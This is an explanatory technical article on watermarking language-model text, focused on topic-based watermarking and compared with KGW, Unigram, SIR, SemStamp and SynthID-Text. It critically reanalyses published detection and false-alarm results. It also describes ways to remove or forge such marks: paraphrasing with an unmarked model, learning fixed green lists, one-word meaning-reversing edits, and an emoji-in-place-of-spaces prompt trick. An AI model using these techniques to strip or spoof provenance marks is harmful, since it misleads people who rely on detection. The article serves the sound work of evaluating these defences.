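# Topic-based watermarking of language model text

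## Green-list watermarks, paraphrasing and spoofing

A watermark for language model text is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers cannot see but anyone with the right key can test for. The watermark makes the model favor certain words as it writes, and a detector later checks whether those words appear in a passage more often than chance would explain. The test shows whether one particular model wrote the passage. It cannot distinguish machine prose from human prose in general, because text from a model without the watermark lacks the pattern.

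Topic-based watermarking (TBW), which Alexander Nemecek, Yuzhou Jiang and Erman Ayday of Case Western Reserve University proposed in April 2024, is a green-list watermark. Green-list watermarks make the model use words from a chosen part of its vocabulary, the green list, more often. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original scheme, known as KGW. Later schemes differ mostly in how they choose the green words, which strongly affects how well the watermark survives paraphrasing and how easily an outsider can forge it.

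### Scores, bias and the z-test

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ)

Here ℓₖ is the score of token k and pₖ is its probability. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

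The watermark acts after the model scores the possible next tokens and before one is drawn. It adds a constant δ, the bias, to the score of every green token, which multiplies that token's weight by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. With that bias, green tokens that held half of the probability at some step now hold 88%, while a single red token (one not on the green list) that held 99% is still drawn 93% of the time. The bias therefore mostly affects steps where several words would fit, and seldom changes the result when one word is nearly certain. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also considered a hard rule that bans red tokens, but found it too crude because "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", and a ban would sometimes forbid it.

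Detection is a matter of counting. The detector needs the rule for the lists but not the model itself, and it computes

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

where n is the number of tokens in the text, g the number of green ones, and γ the green share, the fraction that would be green in text without the watermark. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation of the count if each token were green with probability γ independently of the rest. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a 36-token passage with γ = 0.25 should have held 9 green tokens and held 28. The standard deviation is about 2.6, so the count lies more than seven of them above expectation, and they put the chance of this at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. A common threshold is z > 4, which in theory flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

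For a given rate of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length, so short texts are hard. Predictable texts are hard too, because the bias has few open choices to act on. Kirchenbauer and colleagues made this precise with a quantity they call spike entropy, S = Σ pₖ/(1 + cpₖ), where c is a constant that depends on γ and δ. S is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when one token dominates. If S averages at least S* over the text, the expected number of green tokens is at least

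nS* · γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

For 200 tokens, γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and the measured S of 0.807, the bound is 142 green tokens. The texts averaged 159.5, and 98.4% of them passed the z = 4 threshold, which requires about 128. Most of the misses were low-entropy texts. One, a near-copy of a news story that the model had recited, had a z-score of −1.13.

### Measuring a detector

A detector's true positive rate is the share of marked texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under the curve, ROC-AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

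ROC-AUC can make a detector look better than it is in practice, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. At a 10% false positive rate, a university that checks 1,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 100 people. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, which can be much lower than the AUC suggests. In one test in *SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), KGW still had an AUC of 82.8% on reworded news text but caught only 17.4% of it at the 1% setting. With 500 unmarked texts, the five highest-scoring ones determine the 1% threshold, so small differences between schemes on this stricter measure mean little.

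### Two attacks

A paraphrasing attack rewords marked text so that the detector no longer recognises it. The attacker may work by hand, with a synonym tool or with a second language model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that a weaker second model would spoil the text, and that an attacker with an equally strong one would not need the watermarked model. This argument is less convincing now than it was in 2023, because strong unmarked models are free to download.

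While paraphrasing attacks try to remove a watermark, spoofing attacks try to make text that the watermarked model did not write pass as its output. Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of the field, warn that a provider could be blamed for hateful or dangerous text it never produced. They add that an attacker usually needs many queries to the model to reconstruct the watermark's rule, though the number depends on the rule.

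### What should decide the green list

KGW hashes the last h tokens (one in the basic version), with a secret key if the operator wants the rule private, and uses the result to seed a random split of the vocabulary into green and red lists. The detector repeats this calculation at every position. A word that is green after "the" may be red after "a", so simple word counts reveal little about the lists. To tabulate every list by brute force, an attacker would have to submit |V|^(1+h) tokens to the detector, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and h = 1, that is 2.5 billion tokens, and each increase of one in h multiplies the total by 50,000.

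The drawback is that changing one token also redraws the lists for the h tokens after it, which is why Kirchenbauer and colleagues advised a window of only two or three for this simple rule. Corradetti (2026) worked out in *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks* that the surviving signal is proportional to the number of positions where the token and its whole seeding window are intact. The number of changed words is therefore a rather poor guide to how much of a KGW mark remains. If h = 1 and an attacker replaces half of the tokens, about half of the signal survives when the replaced tokens form one solid block, a quarter survives when they are scattered at random, and none survives when they are every second token.

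Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, reduced the window to zero. Their scheme, Unigram, draws one green list at the start and uses it for every token of every text, so an edit affects only the token it touches. With γ = 0.5, a 200-token text with 160 green tokens has a z-score of 8.5. If an attacker who knows the lists makes the 25 most damaging replacements, 25 green tokens turn red under Unigram and z falls to 4.9. Under KGW with h = 1, each replacement can also turn the next token red, so 50 green tokens turn red and z falls to 1.4. Zhao and colleagues call their watermark twice as robust in the sense that each replacement can turn only half as many green tokens red.

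They also proved that η insertions, deletions or replacements lower z by at most a multiple of η/√n, so a long text can remain detectable after a number of edits proportional to its length. The constant printed in the theorem is too small for the z-score as they define it. In the example above, it allows a loss of at most 2.2, but the true loss is 3.5. Dividing by the missing factor √(γ(1 − γ)) corrects the bound for such replacements, and the conclusion about long texts still holds.

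One drawback of a fixed green list is that it can cause more false alarms. A green word counts as green every time it appears, so an unmarked text that keeps repeating a few green words can score high by accident. When the list changes at each step, a repeated word is sometimes green and sometimes red, and its effects on the score roughly cancel. Zhao and colleagues bound the effect of repetition by a measure of how repetitive the text is, and they used a threshold of 6 instead of 4.

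A single green list is also easier to discover. An attacker can collect watermarked text, look for words that appear more often than they should, and treat those as green. *k-SemStamp* (2024) calls this a critical vulnerability. Zhao and colleagues accepted this weakness in exchange for robustness, arguing that an attacker without the original model would struggle to build a meaningful attack and that the operator can refresh the list from time to time. But their argument concerns attackers who want to remove the watermark, and a forger needs only the list, not the original model.

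A third approach bases the green list on the meaning of the preceding text. *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) described the conflict between KGW and Unigram as one between "attack robustness" (surviving rewording) and "security robustness" (hiding the rule), and proposed a scheme, SIR, designed to have both. At each step, a separate model converts all the preceding text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small trained network converts the embedding into a value for every token in the vocabulary, nearly always close to +1 or −1, and the program adds δ times that value to the token's score. The network is trained to give similar values to similar meanings and to favour no token on average across many texts. Rewording barely changes the embedding, so the token values stay nearly the same unless the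 subject changes, which alters both substantially.

Liu and colleagues reported that their scheme tolerates rewording about as well as a single global list does. But the detector depends on a trained network. The average value over an unmarked text should be zero, and they say they cannot guarantee this for text unlike the training data. The scheme's secrecy also depends on varied lists, and an attacker who collects text on one narrow subject faces lists that are all much alike.

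SemStamp watermarks sentences instead of tokens. An encoder maps each sentence to a point in a space of meanings, and three random planes divide the space into eight regions, so a paraphraser can replace every word of a sentence and still leave it in the same region. The region of the previous sentence seeds a random choice of two valid regions for the next one. The model writes candidate sentences until one falls in a valid region and not too close to a border, or until it reaches a limit on attempts. Detection applies the same z-test to sentences.

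This design makes the model discard many sentences. With γ = 0.25, if sentences fell evenly over the regions, the model would write about four for each one it kept, and more with the border rule. The watermark is also hard to detect in short texts, because a text needs at least six sentences, all of them valid, to reach z = 4. A successor, *k-SemStamp*, rejects fewer sentences by replacing the random planes with clusters learned from text of a given kind, but its mark is less robust when the encoder was tuned on a different kind of text.

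Two 2026 papers continue the work on marking by meaning. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, combine the meaning of the context with that of the candidate token, and report particular strength against translation. *PASA* (2026) proves a lower limit on missed detections for any scheme of its type. The designer can lower that limit only by accepting more distortion of the text, more false alarms, or a mark that survives a narrower range of rewordings.

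### The mark in commercial use

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the method that companies have put into service. Built at Google DeepMind, it uses no green list. It leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes how the program draws tokens from them. A key and the last four tokens seed a set of random functions, each of which gives every token a 0 or a 1. The program draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, using one function per round, in order. The winner becomes the next token, so marked text scores above average on these functions. With two candidates per match, each token's probability, averaged over the seeds, is exactly the same as without the watermark. Google tested the scheme on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and adopted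 it for Gemini.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), and by early December 2026 the company listed it for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI introduced its own watermark, textGrain, starting with users in the EU, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that textGrain's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false positive target, but 17% after a quarter of the words change. This deployed watermark still lacks the tolerance of edits that Unigram and the semantic schemes were designed to provide.

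### Why tolerance of edits invites forgery

A watermark that tolerates more editing can also be easier to forge, in two ways. A green list that stays the same when the text changes is easier to learn, as with Unigram, and anyone who learns it can write new text that passes the test. A forger who hasn't learned the list can instead change what a genuine watermarked text says, and the edited text may still pass.

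If the earlier 200-token text with 160 green tokens states that a drug is safe for children, a forger can replace "safe" with "unsafe" and barely weaken the watermark. Unigram loses at most one green token, which lowers z from 8.5 to 8.3. KGW loses at most two, which lowers it to 8.2. In both cases, the detector attributes to the model, with high confidence, a claim it never made. The bound that Zhao and colleagues proved covers arbitrary edits, so the guarantee that protects the watermark from removal also preserves it in the forged text.

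Edit distance is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, a good paraphrase changes most of the words but keeps the meaning. A forger can reverse the meaning by changing a single word. An ideal watermark would survive the paraphrase but not the forgery. Watermarks based on meaning come closer in principle, but only if the encoder places "safe" and "unsafe" far apart, which an encoder trained to overlook small changes of wording may well not do.

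Providers have so far dealt with this by making weaker claims about what a positive result means. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* tells detector users that a mark means Claude may have processed the text and that someone may have altered it since.

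## How topic-based watermarking works and why its authors favour it

TBW keeps a fixed green list for each of several topics and uses the one that best matches the prompt. This places it between Unigram, which has a single list for all text, and the semantic schemes, which compute new token values as the text goes on. TBW's designers wanted a list that stays the same when someone edits the text, so they tied it to the topic, which is hard to change without spoiling the text.

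### The 2024 proposal

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2024), in *Topic-Based Watermarks for LLM-Generated Text*, described a process with two passes. The model first answers the prompt without a watermark. A topic-modelling program, or a language model asked to do so, then identifies the draft's topics, which for a question about injuries in various sports might be "sports" and "medical injuries". These topics and a secret key determine the green lists. The model then rephrases the draft with the watermark applied. A draft indicates the topic better than a prompt of a few misspelled words, but the model has to write everything twice. For long, clean prompts, the proposal allowed the program to take the topic directly from the prompt.

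The argument for using topics is that an attacker who changes a text's topic to evade detection also loses the text they needed. Suppose a student assigned to write about sports has a watermarked essay on the subject. Rewriting it as an essay on technology might make the detector use the wrong list, but the student could not hand in the result. Misspellings and synonyms don't change the topic, so the detector still uses the right list. Nemecek and colleagues add that an attacker who asks the same model to rephrase the essay gets another essay on sports, with the same mark. That is true of any model that marks everything it writes, and it doesn't help when the attacker rephrases with a model that adds no watermark.

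The argument has a gap: if the topic stays the same, the detector looks at the right list, but the new version may not use the words on it. If the list consisted of the words people normally use to write about sports, the new version would contain many green words, but so would an honest student's essay on sports. The more closely a list follows the natural vocabulary of its topic, the worse it separates marked from unmarked text on that topic.

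The first test was small, using one prompt on each of five topics with OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta. Between 70% and 79% of the 199 tokens counted in each passage were green, with z-scores from 8.8 to 11.3. The paper's "99.99% confidence" is one minus the p-value of each test, not the share of texts the detector classified correctly. The z-scores are also hard to interpret, because five equal lists would give a green share of 0.2, but the printed scores fit a share of about 0.4. With 0.2, the passage on sports would have scored 20.8 instead of 11.3.

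### Building the lists

The redesign of February 2025 dropped both the draft and the key. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2026), in *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models*, the version published in Findings of ACL, present it as a lightweight scheme that needs nothing beyond an ordinary text generation pipeline. The operator builds the lists once for each model:

1. The operator chooses the topics. The main experiments use animals, technology, sports and medicine.
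2. An embedding model converts each topic word and each token in the vocabulary into a vector.
3. A program computes the cosine similarity of each token v to each topic t, which is (eᵥ · eₜ) / (‖eᵥ‖ ‖eₜ‖), where eᵥ and eₜ are the two vectors. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have nothing in common. If a token's highest similarity reaches the threshold τ, set at 0.7, the token joins the list for that topic.
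4. The program deals out all the leftover tokens in rotation, one to each list in turn, like cards.

Every token goes on one of the four lists, and each list holds about a quarter of the vocabulary, so γ = 0.25. The procedure is deterministic, and Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) point out in *The Feasibility of Topic-Based Watermarking on Academic Peer Reviews* that the embedding model, the topics and τ are enough to reproduce the lists.

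When a prompt arrives, KeyBERT extracts the keywords that best represent it, and the program uses them to select one topic. It then adds δ to the score of every token on that topic's list at every step of generation. This takes very little computation because TBW chooses a list once per prompt, whereas SIR has to embed the preceding text repeatedly during generation. When Nemecek and colleagues timed ten prompts on OPT-2.7B, at lengths from 100 to 500 tokens, TBW took about as long as generation without a watermark, and SIR took noticeably longer. This efficiency is a large part of their case for the scheme.

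### A worked example

A 200-token text without the watermark should contain, on average, 200 × 0.25 = 50 tokens from any one list, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 6.12. The default threshold for TBW is a z-score of 4.75. A text with 79 green tokens has a z-score of 4.74, just below the threshold, so detection requires at least 80.

If the chosen list held exactly 25% of the probability at every step, a bias of δ = 2 would raise its share to about 71%, and the text would contain about 142 green tokens, for a z-score of about 15. A bias of δ = 3 would raise the share to about 87%, for about 174 green tokens and a z-score of about 20.

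Real scores are lower. Nemecek and colleagues report a mean of about 11 for Gemma-7B, an open Google model, at δ = 2, and about 15.9 in their tests at δ = 3. Those scores correspond to 117 and 147 green tokens, or 59% and 74% of the tokens. They are probably lower because the bias has little effect where one word is nearly certain. The shortfall is about the size expected if the next word were already settled at roughly a quarter of the steps. Even so, 117 green tokens are well above the 80 needed for detection.

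A larger bias gives higher scores but worse text. With δ = 10, scores on OPT-6.7B passed 24, close to the maximum of 24.5 for a text in which every token is green. But at δ = 5 and above, fewer than half of the word sequences were distinct, compared with more than 70% at δ = 2. Nemecek and colleagues recommend a bias between 2 and 3.

### How much meaning contributes

A threshold of 0.7 is strict when the topic is a single word. "Athletic" may come that close to "sports", and "medical" to "medicine". But a vocabulary is largely word fragments, names, numbers, punctuation and words like "because", which are not close to any of the four topics. The rotation therefore probably places nearly all the tokens, though Nemecek and colleagues don't report how many reach 0.7. If so, the "animals" list is an arbitrary quarter of the vocabulary plus a few animal words, and TBW is close to four Unigram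 lists with a rule for choosing between them.

Their experiments with τ support this reading. On 100 prompts with OPT-6.7B, values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gave nearly the same detection scores. They conclude that an operator can adjust how closely the lists follow meaning without weakening the watermark. But the scores would also stay nearly the same if meaning had little to do with detection.

A test on 1,000 human-written passages, scored with Gemma's vocabulary, covered a wider range of τ. With τ at 0.1 or 0.2, where most tokens should be assigned to lists by meaning, the detector wrongly flagged 33.2% of the passages. At 0.3 it flagged 1.6%, and from 0.4 to 0.9 it never flagged more than 0.9%. So the scheme worked only when the rotation, rather than meaning, assigned most of the tokens. Lists of unequal size may have contributed to the failure at low τ, but the gap in the original argument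 is also a reason to expect it.

As the threshold τ increased from 0.4 to 0.9, the average score of the human passages varied between −0.38 and 0.32 without any trend. The rotation would also explain this. If a change in τ removes one token from the leftovers, every later leftover token moves to a different list, so a tiny change in τ can reassign most of the vocabulary.

Nemecek and colleagues had OPT-6.7B summarise scientific abstracts, using topic lists for five sciences. The watermarked summaries shared more words with the reference summaries than the unmarked ones did (ROUGE-1 scores of 0.190 against 0.158). They attribute this improvement to the technical vocabulary that the lists make more likely.

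In their peer-review study, Nemecek and colleagues give a similar explanation for a much larger effect. They asked a base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model, for 1,000 reviews of machine learning papers, and measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds the text easy to predict. With TBW, 991 reviews had a perplexity of 20 or less, compared with 508 without a watermark. They suggest that the watermark steered the model towards relevant words, but two results count against this. KGW, which ignores meaning, also raised the number, to 840. And when they lowered τ to 0.3, so that more tokens were sorted by meaning, the number for TBW fell to 684, though it should have risen if relevant words were the cause. Favouring any set of words may make a base model's output more predictable, which does not necessarily make it better.

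### Finding the right list

The detector usually has only the finished text, so it must determine which list to use. Nemecek and colleagues compared three methods. Strict detection extracts a topic from the text and uses the list for that topic. Sliding-window detection looks for the topic in successive stretches of the text. Maximum z-score detection scores the text against every list, regardless of topic, and keeps the highest score.

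The tests ran each detection method on 500 watermarked texts per model, with δ = 3. The two methods that look for a topic identified between 51.6% and 58.4% of the texts. Maximum z-score detection identified 99.6% of the OPT-6.7B texts and all of the Gemma-7B texts.

The gap is so wide because detection fails when the guess about the topic is wrong. If 147 of 200 tokens are on one list, the other three lists share the remaining 53, or about 18 each. Against one of those lists, the text scores about −5.3 and looks less watermarked than ordinary prose. The prompts were 100-token extracts from web pages, and the printed examples include ones about a fashion collection and diesel cars. A page about fashion is not obviously closer to medicine than to animals, so the program can easily assign one topic to the prompt and another to the text that follows.

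Peer review should be an easier case, because the conference has the paper and can recover the topic from it. Nemecek and colleagues used four topics suited to the field (theory, applications, models and optimization) and a bias of 2. The detector caught 94.6% of reviews from the base model and 88.0% from a version fine-tuned on real reviews. But when the prompt also contained two sample reviews of other papers, the rate dropped to 62.2%, compared with 97.5% for KGW under the same conditions. Nemecek and colleagues attributed the drop to a mismatch between the samples' topics and the paper's.

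Maximum z-score detection avoids this problem, but it also makes the topic nearly irrelevant on unedited text. The detector doesn't use the text's topic, so it would detect the watermark just as well if the generator had picked one of the four lists at random.

Adding more topic lists weakens the watermark's signal. Nemecek and colleagues went from 4 topics to 32 on Gemma-7B, with δ = 2, τ lowered to 0.5 and 100 prompts. The mean score fell from about 11 to about 7, and detection time rose from 2.0 to 6.6 seconds per text, while a measure of text quality stayed flat. With 32 lists, an unmarked 200-token text should have about 6 tokens on each list. A score of 7 requires only about 23, and the threshold of 4.75 requires 18, so an unmarked text could reach the threshold by repeating one green name a dozen times. The experiment measured scores on marked texts but did not measure false alarms.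 Extra lists are likely to do the most harm by increasing false alarms, since each list gives an unmarked text another chance to score high.

### False alarms

If the assumptions behind the z-test held, a threshold of 4.75 would flag roughly one unmarked text in a million for each list. On 1,000 human-written web passages of 200 tokens, TBW flagged 7 with OPT-6.7B's vocabulary and 2 with Gemma-7B's. A separate run on Gemma with τ = 0.7 flagged 6. KGW and Unigram flagged none, even at a lower threshold of 4.

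| Scheme | Vocabulary | Flagged of 1,000 | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBW | OPT-6.7B | 7 | 0.44 | 1.66 |
| TBW | Gemma-7B | 2 | −0.20 | 1.41 |
| Unigram | OPT-6.7B | 0 | −0.21 | 1.27 |
| Unigram | Gemma-7B | 0 | −0.46 | 1.25 |
| KGW | OPT-6.7B | 0 | −0.11 | 1.03 |
| KGW | Gemma-7B | 0 | −0.19 | 1.10 |

The z-test assumes that scores for human text have a standard deviation of 1, which is nearly true for KGW but not for TBW. TBW's scores have a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 1.66, so the threshold is only 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution with those values would put about 5 in 1,000 human texts above the threshold, close to the 7 that Nemecek and colleagues found.

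Repeated words probably cause much of the extra spread, as they are a problem for any fixed list. If a passage mentions a one-token name nine times, the name's contribution to the count varies by about 1.3 tokens either way under KGW, and by three times as much with a fixed list. Unigram has the same problem but spreads less than TBW, so there must be another cause too. It may be that TBW scores different texts against different lists, some of which contain more common words than others.

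Nemecek and colleagues attribute the better result on Gemma to its larger vocabulary (256,000 tokens against about 50,000), which they think can be divided more precisely by meaning. If the rotation places most tokens, luck is at least as plausible an explanation. A few very common tokens make up a large part of any English text, and the rotation assigns each of them to a list regardless of meaning.

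The low false alarm rates on human text cannot come from maximum z-score detection, at least for Gemma. The four lists cover the whole vocabulary, so at least one must contain 50 or more of a text's 200 tokens. The highest of the four scores is therefore never below zero, and the average over 1,000 texts could not be −0.20. The figures presumably come from a detector that looks up a topic, the kind that missed nearly half of the marked texts. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute both the 0.2% false alarm rate and the 100% detection rate to one detector.

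The published false positive rates for maximum z-score detection come from 500 unmarked texts that the models wrote. At the default threshold, the detector flagged 15.4% of the texts from OPT-6.7B and 1.2% of those from Gemma-7B. Nemecek and colleagues call both rates "extremely low", which is hard to accept for 15.4%. If one text in ten were marked and the rest were unmarked OPT output, most flagged texts would be unmarked.

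Uneven lists could produce a rate like this. Suppose "the", the comma and the full stop landed on the same list and together made up 14% of a text. If that list also held a quarter of the remaining tokens, it would hold 35.5% of the total, or 71 out of 200, and an unmarked text would score 3.4 on it. A detector that keeps the highest score would pick that list nearly every time, and a little repetition in the text would raise the score enough to produce the rate.

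Nemecek and colleagues propose a higher threshold as the remedy, and TBW can still detect most unedited marked text with one. In another of their comparisons, with thresholds set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, TBW caught 99.4% of marked texts from OPT-6.7B and all of those from Gemma-7B. An operator would have to set the threshold by experiment for each model and each set of topics, because the z-test does not predict the error rate. The experiment would also need plenty of human writing, because it is still unknown how often maximum z-score detection flags text written by people.

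## Does the mark survive paraphrasing and editing?

The August 2024 version of the original proposal contained the first paraphrasing test. Nemecek and colleagues had a model rephrase their 199-token marked passage on sports, which had a z-score of 11.30, under four instructions. A plain instruction to rephrase the text cut the score to 1.98, below the test's threshold of 2.5. An instruction to keep to the topic of sports gave 2.58, a related topic such as health gave 2.83, and a wrong topic such as technology gave 1.27. KGW's scores under the same four instructions were 1.10, 2.02, 2.95 and 0.90, so TBW stayed above the threshold twice and KGW once.

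They concluded that TBW withstands rephrasing if the topic stays the same or close to it. But they tested only one passage per instruction, and the result for sports depends on a single token. The printed green shares and z-scores fit rephrasings of about 84 to 91 tokens, less than half the original length. At that length, the sports version would have had 45 green tokens out of 84, and it would have failed with 44. They also describe the attack as using the watermarked model to do the rephrasing. That should have added a fresh mark to the new text, and a score of 1.98 is low for freshly marked text.

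The scores also depend on the unexplained green share of about 0.4. Five equal lists would give a share of 0.2. At that share, the plain rephrasing, which had about 44 green tokens out of 88, would have scored 7 and passed easily. So it is unclear whether the rephrasing removed the mark at all.

The same paper tested TBW and KGW on text in which up to a quarter of the tokens had been changed by inserting, deleting and replacing words. TBW scored about 4 points higher than KGW both before and after the edits, so the test did not show that TBW withstands editing any better.

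### Rewording by PEGASUS and DIPPER

Nemecek and colleagues ran a much larger test of the redesigned scheme, collecting 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts of about 200 tokens for each of two models, OPT-6.7B and Gemma-7B. They reworded the marked texts with PEGASUS, a 2020 summarisation model adapted to paraphrasing, and with DIPPER, a 2023 model built to paraphrase whole passages. They set DIPPER's controls for how many words to change and how much to reorder the text high, at 80 and 60 out of 100.

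After DIPPER, the detectors caught these shares of the marked texts at a 1% false positive rate:

| Scheme | OPT-6.7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TBW | 53.6% | 19.6% |
| Unigram | 51.6% | 3.4% |
| SIR | 24.8% | 19.0% |
| KGW | 12.4% | 5.2% |
| SynthID-Text | 5.8% | 2.4% |

TBW detected the most reworded texts on both models. Its lead over KGW and SynthID-Text is far too large to be due to chance, but its lead over the nearest rival is only 10 texts out of 500 on OPT and 3 on Gemma, which could easily be due to chance. TBW still missed nearly half of the reworded texts from OPT and four fifths of those from Gemma.

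PEGASUS does less damage than DIPPER. In a smaller run on OPT-6.7B, with 50 marked and 50 unmarked texts, TBW caught 98% before rewording, 80% after PEGASUS and 57.5% after DIPPER. Nemecek and colleagues used this run to compare TBW with another watermark, ITS-Edit, whose detector separates marked from unmarked text almost perfectly before rewording if its scores are reversed. Without that reversal, its ROC-AUC was 0.043, far below the 0.5 expected from chance, and it appeared to fail completely. The most likely cause is that the detector outputs p-values, which are low for marked text, while the evaluation treated high values as evidence of a mark. After rewording, ITS-Edit would do poorly even with its scores reversed.

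Unigram is the most informative comparison because it is close to TBW without the topics, so TBW should beat it if tying the list to the topic helps a mark survive rewording. On OPT the two are level at the 1% setting, and Unigram has the higher ROC-AUC after DIPPER paraphrasing on both models (0.955 against 0.945 on OPT, and 0.911 against 0.871 on Gemma).

The exception is Gemma at the 1% setting, where TBW detected 98 texts and Unigram 17. This is hard to reconcile with Unigram's better ROC-AUC unless a few repetitive unmarked texts pushed Unigram's 1% threshold above the scores of most reworded texts. That would be a weakness of Unigram, but it concerns false alarms and does not show that topics protect the mark. TBW also uses a fixed list, so it should sometimes have the same problem.

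### Editing word by word

Nemecek and colleagues also edited up to half of the words in each text, dividing the edits equally between insertions, deletions and replacements. In one version of the test, they chose words at random. In the other, they targeted nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and replaced them with synonyms where they could. They report that TBW held up much better than KGW and SynthID-Text.

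By a rough calculation that counts each word as one token, 100 random edits to a 200-word text leave about 133 of the original words. TBW's green list is fixed, so it keeps about two thirds of its surplus of green tokens, and a z-score of 15.9 falls to about 10.6. KGW needs both a word and its predecessor to stay in place, which holds for only about 37% of the original positions. Unigram should do as well as TBW in this test, since its list is also fixed.

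Few real attackers would edit text this way, because doing so ruins it. Nemecek and colleagues stopped at 25% in 2024 for that reason.

The emoji attack might do more harm. A user asks the model to write an emoji in place of every space, then turns the emojis back into spaces. In the 2024 paper, the researchers expected their scheme to fail against this attack, but they did not measure the effect. Under KGW, each word's list depends on the emoji before it, which the user has removed. TBW's lists don't depend on neighbouring tokens, but many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, and the rotation can put the two on different lists.

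### How even the comparison was

TBW ran with a bias of 3 in these tests, while the rival schemes appear to have run with their software library's default settings. KGW's defaults are a bias of 2 and a green share of 0.5. If every word were equally likely at each step, a 200-token text would have a z-score of about 10.8 with KGW's defaults and about 20 with TBW's settings. TBW therefore started with a stronger signal before rewording. On Gemma, TBW's mean score is about 11 with a bias of 2 and 15.9 with a bias of 3. If rewording removes the same proportion of the surplus of green words in both cases, the lower bias would also cut TBW's scores after rewording by about 30%.

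A stronger bias also distorts the text more. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) treats this trade-off as the central problem for watermarks that adjust a model's scores, and derives formulas that link the settings to detection power and distortion. A fair comparison would tune every scheme to the same level of distortion and then reword the texts. Without one, it is unclear how much of TBW's lead over KGW comes from its design rather than its settings. TBW probably used the larger bias, but it did no better than Unigram on OPT.

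In the paraphrasing tests, Nemecek and colleagues also supplied the detector with the topic to use, which avoided the topic errors described earlier. They recommend maximum z-score detection for general use and write that it separates texts nearly perfectly "even under strong adversarial attacks", but their published figures for this method cover only unedited text.

Its results after rewording would probably be worse than those in the table, because it needs a higher threshold to keep false positives at 1%. The higher threshold matters little for unedited marked text, which scores high. But only 53.6% of reworded texts pass, so many of them must score close to the threshold, and a small rise would exclude them.

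### Text quality

Most of the quality tests used a bias of 2, so they don't show how the stronger mark in the paraphrasing tests affects text quality. The exception is a perplexity test on OPT-6.7B, in which TBW's perplexity rose moderately at a bias of 3 but was still the lowest of the watermarks compared. But perplexity can mislead. Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAMARK* that text full of repeated sentences gets a low perplexity because repetition is easy to predict.

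Twelve people rated 20 texts on a five-point scale. Marked texts from OPT scored 0.12 to 0.28 points lower than unmarked ones, depending on the criterion. Marked texts from Gemma scored slightly higher than unmarked ones for overall quality (3.50 against 3.40). Nemecek and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's larger vocabulary, but each average covers only five texts, so the difference may reflect which texts they picked.

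GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated OPT text for 20 prompts. Its mean fluency scores were 3.20 without a watermark, 3.10 for TBW, 3.00 for SynthID-Text and 2.65 for Unigram. SynthID-Text is designed to leave the probability of each token unchanged on average, so the 0.2 gap between it and unwatermarked text is probably mostly noise. The ratings are some evidence that TBW text reads better than Unigram text, but they don't suggest that a bias of 2 does serious harm.

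### Peer reviews

The peer-review study gave TBW and KGW the same bias of 2. Nemecek and colleagues reworded 1,000 Llama-3.1-8B reviews per setting, and the detectors then caught these shares:

| Model | Reworded by | TBW | KGW | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | PEGASUS | 84.7% | 47.7% | 13.5% |
| Base | DIPPER | 87.6% | 75.4% | 17.3% |
| Base with two sample reviews | PEGASUS | 58.0% | 58.0% | 35.9% |
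| Base with two sample reviews | DIPPER | 51.7% | 74.8% | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuned | PEGASUS | 58.3% | 43.7% | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuned | DIPPER | 58.4% | 65.7% | 15.9% |

TBW does clearly better on the base model, but after DIPPER paraphrasing, KGW does better in the other two settings. Those settings are more realistic, because a reviewer who wants a usable review would not rely on a base model with no examples. Six human raters gave the base model's reviews 2.07 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.60 for the fine-tuned model's.

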